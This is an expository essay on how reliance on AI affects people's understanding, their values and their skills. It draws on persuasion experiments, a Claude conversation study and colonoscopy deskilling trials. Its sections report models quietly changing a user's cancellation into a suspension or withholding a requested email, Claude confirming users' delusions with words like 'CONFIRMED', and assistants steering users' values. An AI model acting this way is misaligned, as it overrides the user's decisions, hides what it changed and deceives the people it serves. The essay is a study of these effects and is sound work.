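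People can also misjudge how well they understand an explanation. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, gave 85 people, most of them students, either a standard chatbot or one of three versions designed to make them think. In one task, they used it until they felt they understood an academic concept. Users of the standard chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5, but scored 1.90 out of 3 when a researcher marked their explanations. Users of a version that made them explain the concept back rated themselves lower, at 4.32, but scored higher, at 2.36.

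The difference in marks on that task could be due to chance. On a harder task, a puzzle about weighing coins, people whose chatbot gave hints instead of solutions did clearly better than those who used the standard version. But everyone in the experiment used some form of AI, so the experiment can't show that a chatbot makes people more overconfident than a textbook would. The comparison between versions is also imperfect, because the standard one gave longer answers and lacked the quizzes and summaries that the others offered.

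### From puzzles to ordinary work

Short puzzles with planted errors could exaggerate surrender because they differ from ordinary use. Few people would keep using a chatbot that was wrong half the time, and in ordinary use its mistakes aren't always the ones people find most tempting. People at work often ask about subjects they know well, can check other sources, and may lose more than 20 cents by getting something wrong. They also have months to learn where a system fails, while Shaw and Nave's participants had a single session.

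On the other hand, the puzzles were unusually easy to check. People missed the error even though adding 10 cents to $1.10 takes a couple of seconds. A legal opinion or a twenty-page report takes much longer to check, and feedback on a bad business decision may take a year to arrive, if it comes at all. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that people often accept plausible errors they could have caught, but can't show how often this happens at work.

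*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of AI and critical thinking at work, relies on what people remember. It surveyed 319 knowledge workers (people who mainly work with information) and collected 936 examples of how they used AI. All of them used it at least once a week, according to THE Journal's *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025). Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own skills reported more.

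The survey's result points in the same direction as Shaw and Nave's finding about trust. But the survey measured how much effort people said they made, and people who adopt an answer as their own may sincerely remember having thought it through. Less effort also isn't always a bad sign, since some people may trust AI most on tasks it does well. The title of Al-Sibai's news report on the survey, *People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills* (2025), goes beyond the evidence, because a survey of reported effort can't show whether anyone lost a skill.

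### Students who lost and regained their judgement

*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues, 2026) is a case study that examines surrender more closely, over several months. The researchers surveyed 43 senior software engineering students who built a web application in teams, and held group discussions with eight of the teams. The teachers encouraged the students to use AI. Many students did not know the programming tools the project required, and they had only a few weeks for each stage.

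Some students began by asking AI to set up the project and ended up with code they couldn't follow. When it broke, they asked the AI for a fix, got a new error, and asked again. One student tried to check an answer by asking a second AI model the same question, and got similar answers. A member of another team said that nobody in it felt they knew more than the AI, so they saw no reason not to trust it. But knowing less than an adviser is a good reason to defer only if the adviser is reliable enough for the task, and these students couldn't tell whether the AI was.

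The students repeatedly denied that AI had made their architectural decisions, which are decisions about how the parts of a program fit together. Yet one student had asked AI which files a working back end needed and what to put in them. Cassee and colleagues point out that the answer determined much of the architecture, perhaps without the student realising it. Students could therefore believe they had made the design decisions because they hadn't noticed handing any over to AI.

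The puzzle solvers became more confident with AI, but several of these students described shame, frustration and a loss of ownership. One said, "It doesn't feel like my work." A likely reason is that the students saw their programs fail, while most of the puzzle solvers never learned which answers were wrong. The AI may not have been the only cause of the students' low mood, since some also found the project itself pointless.

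Some students later regained their judgement. The teachers had eased the deadlines and added a lecture and a lab on working with AI, and students said the lighter workload gave them time to learn about the tools. They also began making AI work in small steps that they could test, editing its plans before it wrote code, and asking it to explain what it had written. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much each change helped, and Cassee and colleagues chose not to count how many students surrendered or recovered.

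Students who kept using their own judgement throughout usually had relevant knowledge from the start. One had used nearly all the same tools in an earlier job, reviewed everything the AI wrote and could fix it when it failed. Another gave the AI only tasks they already knew how to do, so they worked faster and could still catch mistakes. A student with less knowledge also rejected a change that the AI kept recommending, but had to reconsider the decision each time because the AI seemed to know more.

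## Influence on people's values and wishes

Ownership, the condition that a person's wishes be her own, is the hardest of the five conditions to test. If a machine has changed what a person wants, she will judge the result by her new wish and find that it suits her. She has no check like the one in the bat-and-ball problem, where anyone who thinks the ball costs 10 cents can find the mistake by adding up the prices.

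Suppose a man with no holiday plans asks a chatbot where to go. It suggests Lisbon, describes the trams and custard tarts, and books the flights once he likes the idea. He feels that he chose Lisbon because he had it in mind before the flights were booked. That feeling depends on how closely the outcome matches his wish, and they match just as closely when the chatbot supplied both.

### When a wish is one's own

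In a 1971 essay on freedom of the will, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people have wishes about their own wishes. In one of his examples, a drug addict craves the drug but wants to be rid of the craving, so when he gives in, he acts on a desire he doesn't identify with. Another is glad of his craving and identifies with it. On this account, a wish is a person's own if she wants it to move her to act.

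The man going to Lisbon passes this test, since he is happy that he wants to go. But he would also pass if the chatbot had convinced him that people of taste prefer Lisbon, because influence can affect the higher wish too. Another philosopher, John Christman, later proposed asking how a wish arose and whether the person would have resisted if he had paid attention to the process. The man probably wouldn't mind learning that the chatbot picked Lisbon because he had mentioned liking old trams, but he might well mind learning that an airline had paid for the suggestion.

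The political theorist Steven Lukes explained in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) why such influence is easy to miss. One party can use power to win an open dispute, to keep an issue from coming up, or to shape what people want so that they never object. Counting complaints won't reveal this last use of power. But an observer who says that contented people don't really want what they have may be substituting her own preferences for theirs. She needs evidence of what they would have wanted without the influence, and experiments can provide some by comparing people who were exposed to it with people who weren't.

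### Reasons, manipulation and borrowed judgement

One way an AI system could change what the manager wants from a supplier is by persuading her with reasons. Suppose she cares most about price. The system might tell her that the cheapest supplier has had two factory fires, and she might decide that safety matters more. She can check whether the fires happened and go back to her old priority if they didn't.

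The system could instead mention the fires without saying that they happened 30 years ago, or exploit her fear of being blamed. Either would be manipulation, which bypasses a person's judgement. Even if nobody misleads her, she could let the system judge for her by adopting its priorities.

A person's wishes remain her own when she is persuaded by reasons, but not when she is manipulated. A judgement she takes from another source becomes hers only if she weighs it. These distinctions are hard to draw in practice, because a system can offer reasons faster than anyone can weigh them.

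### Out-arguing the champions

AI systems are now very good at changing opinions in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many returned for a second experiment after practising against the AI that had beaten them.

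| Human persuaders | How far they shifted agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. The AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

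The AI seems to have won mainly because it wrote much more. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The researchers had told the AI to persuade by providing information, so this looks more like persuasion by reasons than manipulation. Still, six replies of that average length come to nearly 1,800 words, more than most people could check in a quarter of an hour. People rated their opinions straight after the conversation, so the ratings don't show lasting changes in anyone's views.

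### Suggestions in the middle of a sentence

People can see when the other side in a conversation about policy is arguing for something, but a writing assistant's influence is less obvious. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without help, while others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which the researchers had secretly instructed to favour one side. The side it favoured considerably affected both what people wrote and the views they reported in a survey afterwards.

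The researchers call this latent persuasion. The assistant makes some views easier to express than others, and this can happen even if nobody designed it to favor a view. They warn that users may be unable to tell which views a model favors. Someone who presses a key to accept the next few words is probably thinking about finishing the sentence rather than about the view those words express.

The experiment shows what a heavily slanted assistant can do, but an ordinary one may do much less. In early trials, GPT-3 switched sides when writers argued strongly against its assigned view, so the researchers added a second hidden instruction to keep it on that view. They also chose a topic on which few people have firmly held views.

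Reading AI-written text can also shift people's views. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) tested summaries of four publicly debated topics. People who saw an AI summary among their search results ended up closer to its position than people who saw none, both in their attitudes and in the policies they supported. Summaries at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than those in the middle.

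### What 1.5 million conversations show

Outside experiments, nobody knows what users would have thought without the machine. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of ordinary use, defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are false, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions conflict with her values. Values here are lasting principles rather than passing preferences.

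Their example is a woman deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system might falsely convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife when she cares more about wildlife, which would make her value judgement inauthentic. Or it might draft a public comment that doesn't express her view but that she sends anyway. The false belief is a failure of understanding, and the comment is a failure of responsiveness. Only the inauthentic value judgement is directly a failure of ownership.

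A transcript rarely shows a person's deeper values, so the researchers mainly measured potential, meaning whether a conversation could lead to one of these distortions. A conversation can have this potential without causing harm. A doctor has a great deal of it, because she explains the illness and controls the prescription, yet most patients are better off for seeing her. Likewise, someone who has a chatbot write a difficult message to his brother may be entirely happy with the message.

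The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest on a scale from "none" to "severe".

| | Severe potential | Signs that it actually happened |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgements | between 0.01% and 0.1% | none found |
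| Distorted actions | between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

These shares are small, but if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort beliefs. The risk was higher in conversations about personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

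The false beliefs usually started as users' own suspicions, which Claude agreed with, and Claude rarely invented them. When some users believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". In the cases of distorted action, people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and often regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me".

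The number of detected cases is probably a lower bound, because the method depends on what users reveal in the same conversation. Someone who regrets a message may never come back to say so, and someone who holds a false belief doesn't know it is false. The problem is worst for values, because a person who has fully adopted a machine's values has nothing to regret, so finding no cases is only weak evidence that this is rare.

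Mistakes by the rating model could instead make the rates too high. Wrongly flagging one harmless conversation in 2,000 would by itself produce a rate of 0.05%, about the same as the figure for distorted beliefs. In tests, over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the conversations and rating models also come from the company. Outsiders can reuse the published rating instructions on other chatbots, but they can't easily check the original transcripts.

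In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did those in which users had actually come to hold distorted beliefs. Approval was well below average in conversations with signs of distorted actions or value judgements, probably because those signs often included regret. Approval is therefore a poor guide to whether a chatbot has misled someone, and companies use such ratings to train their models. In a test on invented conversations, Anthropic's preference model, which scores answers during training, neither strongly favoured nor strongly penalised disempowering answers.

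Moderate and severe potential for disempowerment also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether this happened because the models changed, the users changed, or different kinds of users began leaving ratings.

### Asking for a verdict

Many of these users had asked the machine to judge for them. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied this habit in *LLMs as Oracles*. They distinguished users who ask for a verdict on a personal matter, such as "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?", from users who ask what might make the criticism fair or unfair and then judge for themselves. Fifty-two people donated chat histories containing about 140,000 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The share of messages in which they asked for a verdict, a decision or a ready-made text rose steadily over that period.

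Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named the role they gave AI most often. As a group, they ranked having AI make decisions fourth among their uses, but it was first. After seeing an analysis of their messages, about two thirds expressed surprise, and one asked, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" Nineteen said they wanted to rely on AI less in this way.

There were few donors, and they were unusually heavy users. The analysis also gave their habit an unflattering description, "tell me what to think or do". People can ask for a verdict without obeying it, as when they ask a friend "Should I quit?" but mostly want to talk it over.

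A second experiment suggests that people do treat machines differently from friends. Cheng and colleagues had 520 people discuss a personal decision with an AI system or with what they believed was another person. The "person" was also an AI system playing a role. People asked for verdicts, decisions or ready-made texts in 20% of their messages to the AI and 11% of those to the supposed human.

The chatbot's behaviour also affects how often people ask for such answers. In a three-week study with 1,015 people, these requests made up 5.4% of messages to a chatbot that took the user's side, 5.5% to one that contradicted the user, and 4.4% to a balanced one. Users may be responding to how definite a chatbot is as much as to whether it agrees with them.

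### Changing one's mind

Owning a wish includes being able to drop it, and an assistant that remembers a user's earlier wishes can make that harder. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, tested this with 360 people who imagined investing in a start-up. They first worked with an AI assistant to write a letter supporting the start-up. When its main backer pulled out, they told the assistant to write a letter cancelling their own investment. For 60 of them, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, and it did not tell them about the change.

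Forty-five of the 60 people sent the altered letter, and eleven of those still said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. The group also gave no higher ratings for whether the assistant had questioned their decision or tried to change their mind than people whose assistant had done as they asked. This is similar to the choice blindness experiments, in which people defended a face they had not picked. People seem not to have experienced the altered letter as an attempt to influence them, although Yang can't tell whether they noticed the new wording and accepted it.

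When the assistant openly objected before writing anything, only 47% to 60% of people sent a letter, compared with 88% of those whose assistant complied. But every letter sent after an objection was a cancellation. Although the objections took up people's time and sometimes stopped them from acting, people could see the disagreement and overrule it.

The money was imaginary and the assistant followed a script, so participants had little reason to read closely. Many were also half-hearted about cancelling, as 43% of those with an obedient assistant later said they would rather suspend. But real models can behave like the scripted one. Yang had six of them help a simulated founder decide whether to take a company public. The founder then chose to stay private and asked for an email telling the board. The models wrote the email as asked in only nine of 90 responses. In another 36 they changed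 the decision to a pause or delay, and in 45 they withheld the email.

Holding people to an earlier wish can also help them. In one account Yang collected, a programmer had told an assistant not to write complete code for him, because he wanted to learn. When he later asked for it anyway, the assistant refused, and he was delighted. In Frankfurt's terms, he identified with the wish to learn rather than the wish for a shortcut. The important difference from the case of the altered letter is that he had asked the assistant to hold him to his earlier wish.

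### Scoring assistants

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well AI assistants support people's capacity to shape their own future. They tested 25 models on six behaviours, including whether a model asks clarifying questions, leaves important decisions to the user and avoids manipulating the user's values. They tested each behaviour with 500 questions from simulated users, and another AI model marked the answers. Average scores ranged from 24% for asking clarifying questions to 42% for avoiding value manipulation.

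In the test for value manipulation, the user has an unusual priority, such as a love of palindromes, that conflicts with a conventional one, such as money. A model scores well if it helps the user follow the unusual priority and badly if it steers them towards the money. Anthropic's models did best overall across the six behaviours but worst on this one, with 25%. They scored 60% on leaving important decisions to the user, while models from Elon Musk's company xAI scored 18%. A single score for "agency" would hide that a model can leave decisions to people and still steer them towards different values.

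Whether the push is wrong depends on how the model does it. If someone were turning down a better salary because the other employer's name is a palindrome, a friend would surely say something, and that would pass Christman's test. Human raters also disagreed a good deal about which answers supported agency. The scores come from single exchanges with models from 2025 and earlier, so they can't show whether months of use change what a person wants. Sturgeon and colleagues discourage treating the scores as a ranking.

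### Friends, books and advertisements

An obvious objection is that other people shape everyone's wishes all the time, so if a wish had to start inside a person to be her own, nobody would have wishes of their own. Children pick up their parents' tastes, novels make readers want to move to Paris, and advertisers spend fortunes on making people want shoes. In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) argue that a person's preferences arise through relationships, and that this makes individuality possible.

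This is right, so an AI system having suggested a wish is not in itself an argument against it. A reason is just as good whether it comes from a machine or a friend, and a manipulative friend can do more harm than a clumsy chatbot.

But a friend who recommends Lisbon doesn't usually also compare the hotels, book the flights and report on how well it all went. An AI system can do all of these, so the man has fewer chances to run into something that makes him reconsider. Schiller and colleagues also point out that a human assistant has a life and a point of view of her own, while an AI assistant exists only in relation to its user. Friends get bored, disagree and want to go to Greece instead, whereas a chatbot tends to agree and is available at any hour.

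A single AI system that a million people ask about what matters in a marriage could tilt all its answers the same way, while their friends would give a great variety of answers. The system could likewise lead many managers to drop the same supplier. Advertising and social media feeds already reach people on that scale, and some online shops both suggest what people might want and sell it to them. AI systems differ mainly in combining that reach with something close to a private conversation.

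People can also use a machine's advice to find out what they already want. Cheng and colleagues cite research showing that people's reactions to the result of a coin flip reflected what they had preferred beforehand. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her job and feels disappointed when it says "yes" has learned something about her own wishes. She will only benefit if she pays attention to that reaction before acting on the advice.

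## Losing the skill to do without the machine

The withdrawal condition is met if a person could take a task back, or go elsewhere, without too much difficulty or loss. After three years of letting an AI system write her supplier reports, the manager still has the right to compare the suppliers herself. But the work that once took her a day may now take a week, and she may do it worse. If everyone in her department is also out of practice, the company can't easily take the work back either.

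### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described how people lose this skill in factories and aircraft that mostly run themselves. Designers often see the operator as unreliable and automate as much of the job as they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers couldn't automate, and has to take over when something goes wrong.

Automation leaves people the hardest parts of the job but takes away the practice that prepared them for those parts. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. After years of only watching the controls, an experienced operator may have become a beginner again. Yet she has to step in when the plant is behaving strangely, which takes more skill than usual.

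Operators' knowledge fades along with their manual skill. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves mainly by trying things and seeing the results. They also need to know what the plant is doing at the moment. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time. The automatic controls may also have hidden the fault by compensating for it until it was too big to correct.

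The manager could face the same problem if her AI system handles all the ordinary comparisons and leaves her only the unusual cases, such as a supplier whose factory has flooded. She would have to judge how long the recovery will take and which promises to believe, without the experience she used to gain from hundreds of routine cases.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have anything to do. Some operators seem to have noticed that they were losing their skills. At one plant she knew of, operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present.

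### Lost, never learned or no longer trusted

People can become dependent on a machine in different ways. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses "deskilling" to mean the decay of a person's skill through long disuse. This is fairly easy to detect in principle, because old test results show what the person could once do.

A beginner who has always worked with AI may never acquire the skill. This is hard to notice, because she has no earlier results to compare her work with and her output may look as good as anyone's. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that records of AI use mostly show people applying skills they already have, and reveal little about whether newcomers are developing any. The paper says the usual data couldn't show AI eroding learning on a large scale, but it doesn't claim that this is already happening.

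An organisation can lose a skill through staff turnover, even if no employee gets worse at it. Suppose a tenth of a firm's staff leave each year, and their replacements have only ever worked with AI. After seven years, fewer than half the staff (0.9⁷, or 48%) could do the job unaided. Bainbridge had the same worry about automated plants. She thought they were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

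Someone can also keep a skill but stop trusting it. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), researchers surveyed people three times about how they solved problems. The share who treated AI as normal for regular work rose from 19% to 65%. By the last survey, 74% consulted it on difficult problems, but only 59% felt confident checking its answers to complex ones. The paper describes an erosion of skill, but here it measured confidence. People who can still do the work but no longer believe they can will hand it over anyway, and may then lose the skill through lack of use.

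### Colonoscopies in Poland

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed over 2,000 colonoscopies.

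Before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it arrived, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. That is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. With the software on, they found at least one in 25.3% of patients.

The patients in the second period were slightly younger than those in the first, which should lower the rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged. A bigger worry is that doctors may have looked less carefully in the second period because they were busier. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many colonoscopies. The researchers had no data on how long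 each inspection took.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a further criticism, that the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy didn't fall, though it would be expected to if the doctors had lost skill. But the doctors found only about 90 advanced adenomas across both periods, too few to reveal a modest decline.

These doctors were also probably not out of practice. They had 28 years of experience on average, and they still did almost half their colonoscopies without the software after it arrived. Three months on that schedule is unlikely to make someone forget how to recognise a growth. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had become less motivated, focused and responsible when working without help. If so, they had got into the habit of looking less carefully, which might be much quicker to reverse than a loss of skill.

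### Colonoscopies in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without detection software, then with it, and then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of five millimetres or more, a measure that is quicker to record than adenomas because it needs no laboratory test.

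| Share of patients with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did reliably worse after the software was gone. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had it, but afterwards they didn't find reliably more than they had at the start, so they seem to have learned little from it.

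The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, so any effect on their attention was probably stronger and may fade once they stop using it. The Norwegian trial was also too small to settle the matter. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. These doctors also hadn't benefited from the software, so they had little reason to rely on it.

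Other research on colonoscopy is mildly reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and others in which doctors' detection without software held steady after clinics introduced it, though doctors may improve over three years anyway. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with detection software later did better colonoscopies than those who trained without it. They compared only six doctors.

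### Learning with a machine that does the work

Detection software marks something on a screen, whereas a chatbot can do a beginner's whole exercise. The best evidence on learning comes from a school experiment in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025). Nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers, or no AI, and then took an exam without help.

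During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised students' marks by 48% and the tutor raised them by 127%. In the exam, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while the tutor's users did about as well as students without AI. The chatbot's users also didn't realise they had learned less. The exam came straight after the practice, so the experiment didn't measure how much students remembered later. The results suggest that the harm came from getting answers too easily, since much the same AI did no damage when it withheld them. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports that students learned more from a carefully designed AI tutor than in class.

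Programmers show a similar pattern. *How AI impacts skill formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment at Anthropic in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar library (a set of ready-made code) with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and the assistant didn't reliably save time. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a programmer most needs to supervise an AI system. But people who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do well. The sample was small and the quiz followed immediately, though the result ran against Anthropic's commercial interest.

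Not every experiment finds harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people did a work task with or without AI and then answered questions about it unaided. Those who had used AI did no worse, and the less educated among them did slightly better. The questions covered what they had learned from one task, which is easier to keep than a general skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse than the others once they had to work without it. But they chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more often.

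Few studies cover several years. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were linked to slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI. These elite users may use AI to practise more rather than to avoid practising, or they may be people who would improve however they used AI.

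The most widely reported study provides some of the weakest evidence. In 2025, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had 54 people write essays using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools, while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. Connections between brain regions were weakest in the ChatGPT group, and most people in that group couldn't quote a sentence from the essay they had just written. *Brainrot* (2026) cites the study as part of its evidence that heavy reliance on AI risks cognitive decline.

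The recordings don't support that. Someone who takes the lift uses her legs less than someone on the stairs, but that doesn't show how well she can climb them. To test that ability, the researchers had to take ChatGPT away, and only 18 people came back for that session. Those who had been writing with ChatGPT had also had three fewer sessions of practice at writing unaided than the people they were compared with. The failure to quote is more interesting, because it suggests that people hadn't taken in the text they presented as their own.

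### How strong the evidence is

Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that relying on AI for mental tasks may weaken critical thinking and memory in some contexts. They called the research "nascent" and said that it can't yet separate a short-term adjustment to a new tool from a lasting change. They understated the Polish result by reporting a drop of 6%, when the rate fell by six percentage points, or about a fifth of its original level. The Norwegian trial, which came after they wrote, weakens the case for lasting loss.

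The evidence that beginners learn less when AI gives them answers is fairly good, because it comes from randomised experiments. The evidence that experts lose skills they already have is much weaker. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence in only one study, the Polish one. The weaker evidence about experts is little comfort to an organisation, because its experts retire and beginners replace them.

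### GPS and the stars

Losing a skill doesn't necessarily mean losing control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They don't count this as disempowerment, because she can still see where she is and go where she wants. In their view, losing a skill disempowers a person only if she needed it to perceive the world accurately, to judge by her own values or to act on them.

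Andy Clark and David Chalmers give a more radical defence of relying on tools in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, just as another person would recall it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's memory, since he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts what it says. By the same reasoning, a manager with a dependable AI system still has the ability to compare suppliers, though it is now located in the system.

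The risk that an AI system will break down doesn't show that its users lack control. Brains break down too, and nobody thinks a healthy person lacks control of her life because she might have a stroke. But an AI system differs from the notebook that Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease in "The Extended Mind", uses as his memory. Otto wrote the entries himself, or at least accepted them at the time. An AI system produces new answers that its user has never examined, and its developer can change how it produces them overnight, which no company can do to a person's brain.

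If Clark and Chalmers are right and the AI system is part of the manager's mind, then taking it away is something like injuring her, and whoever owns it owns part of her ability to think. The terms on which she can keep the tool then matter more, so their view is a poor reason to stop worrying that she could lose it.

### When losing a skill means losing control

People who lose a skill also lose control if they need that skill to judge the tool. A sailor can check her GPS against a lighthouse without knowing any astronomy, because recognising a wrong position takes a different skill from calculating the right one. A doctor who can't spot adenomas has no similar check on software that looks for them. She can reject its false alarms if she looks closely, but she can't notice the growths it misses. Programmers who can't find errors in code are in much the same position.

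The claim also holds where the tool can fail or disappear when people have no choice but to do the task themselves. The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had to fly by hand at short notice in the middle of the Atlantic, whereas a writer whose chatbot goes down for an afternoon can wait for it to come back.

Keeping the skill to do without a machine also protects people when its supplier can change the terms. The United States government runs GPS, and until 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. Users who could navigate another way had less to fear from that decision. The supplier of a commercial AI system might raise its price, add a restriction or make it favour advertisers. A person without the skill could still switch to a rival product, but that doesn't help much if the rivals all have the same fault.

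Outside these cases, people can lose a skill without losing any control that matters. Most people who once did long division by hand can still tell when a calculator's answer is absurd, calculators rarely fail, and a replacement costs a few dollars.

### What it would cost a clinic to go back

Suppose a clinic that does 500 colonoscopies a month with detection software is considering switching it off. If we take the Polish rates at face value, its doctors found adenomas in 142 patients a month before they had the software, and they find them in about 127 now with it.

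If the clinic switched the software off, its doctors would find adenomas in 112 patients in the first month. A director who looked up the old record would expect 142, but the doctors have lost some of the skill they had when that record was set. They would miss adenomas in 14 or 15 patients that they would have found with the software's help.

How long this lasts depends on what the doctors have lost. If they recover at a steady pace, they pass the software's rate a little under halfway back to their old one (2.9 of the 6 percentage points). The total shortfall up to then is:

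| Time until the doctors regain their old rate | Patients with missed adenomas, compared with keeping the software |
|---|---|
| Two months | 7 |
| One year | 42 |
| Never | 174 every year |

Doctors might regain their old detection rate in two months if they have only stopped looking as hard. A year is more plausible if their skill has decayed. Doctors who trained with the software and never learned to work without it have no old rate to regain. Research that Pedersen and colleagues cite suggests that trainees need several hundred colonoscopies to reach adequate detection. At 50 a month, that would take most of a year, and they would need a supervisor who still has the skill.

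On these figures, if a clinic turned off the software and its doctors recovered their skills within a year, it would end up finding more adenomas than with the software. However, the difference between 25.3% and 28.4% could be due to chance, and many trials have found that such software helps. Any organisation in this position would still face losses before any gains, so a director who has to answer for this quarter's results will probably leave the software on.

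The supplier can work this out too. If it raises its price by $50,000 a year, the director has to weigh that sum against 42 missed adenomas, and will almost certainly pay. She could instead buy a rival's product, and a comparison that Pedersen and colleagues cite found only minor differences between manufacturers. That option protects the clinic if one supplier raises its price, but if the whole industry did so, or a fault turned up in all the products, the clinic would need doctors who could work without them. It can limit their loss of skill by having them practise unaided, though the Polish doctors worked unaided on about half their cases and their detection rate still fell.

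## What society knows when machines do the thinking

When people rely on machines to help them decide, a group can end up knowing less even if each member decides better than before. One reason is that its members may all make the machine's mistakes instead of their own. For example, a clinic can learn that its doctors miss too many growths by comparing its results with another clinic's. The comparison is much less useful if both use the same detection software, because they will tend to miss the same growths. Members may also stop producing the knowledge that everyone else relies on.

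### When everyone asks the same adviser

Suppose 101 people vote on a question with two possible answers, such as whether a bridge is safe, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. On average, about 61 people vote correctly, and the number rarely drops below the 51 needed for a majority. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result, now known as the jury theorem, in 1785.

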